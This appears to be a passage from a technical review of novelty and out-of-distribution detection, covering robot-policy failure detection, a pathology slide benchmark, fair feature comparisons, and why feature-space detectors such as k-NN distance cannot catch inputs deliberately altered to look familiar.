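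The test also differed from novelty detection because "normal" meant that the robot had succeeded at the task, and a robot can fail at a familiar task or succeed at a new one. Izzo and colleagues created the examples that called for further reasoning by mixing the features of successful and failed attempts. The results show which score was more useful to this decision system, but they do not directly give an AUROC for novel inputs.

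The best results, 85.8% with SmolVLA and 87.5% with π₀, came from a Gaussian mixture on combined visual and language features. Izzo and colleagues did not compute the k-NN distance on those features, so the gap between these results and those of the k-NN distance reflects changes in both the score and the features. Combining the features added less than two points.

### What counts as the same features

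Even when all detectors start from the same embeddings, a test does not necessarily compare their scores alone. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their method with 40 other detectors on more than 14,700 microscope slides of tissue. All the methods started from the same embeddings, taken from large pretrained networks, and the new method outperformed all 40.

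Kahya and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the embeddings for the rival methods, because many of these need a classifier's logits or internal features. Their own method skipped this step and compared each slide's embedding directly with a prototype of each disease, built from a written description and one example slide. The rival methods therefore relied on an extra network whose training could have discarded useful differences, and they did not use the descriptions. The result supports the method as a whole, but it cannot show that the method's score would be better if all methods used the same features and information.

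### Inputs made to look familiar

In all these tests, the novel inputs are unusual by accident. Somebody who wants an input to pass can instead alter it until the network gives it a feature vector close to that of a normal input. The k-NN distance then has to be low as well, because for any reference vector z_i

r_k(z) ≤ r_k(z_i) + ‖z − z_i‖.

If a typical normal vector has an r_k of 0.30 and the altered input's vector is 0.05 away from it, the altered input's r_k is at most 0.35. The one-class SVM's score also changes little over that distance unless the kernel is very narrow. Adjusting k, ν or γ cannot solve the problem. If the two vectors coincide, no detector that uses only those features can tell the inputs apart.

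Pasarkar and Dieng warn that novelty detectors "can fail under adversarial or shifting conditions" and recommend combining them with monitoring and human oversight. Their benchmark contains no deliberately disguised inputs, so its high AUROCs do not indicate how often such inputs would escape detection.
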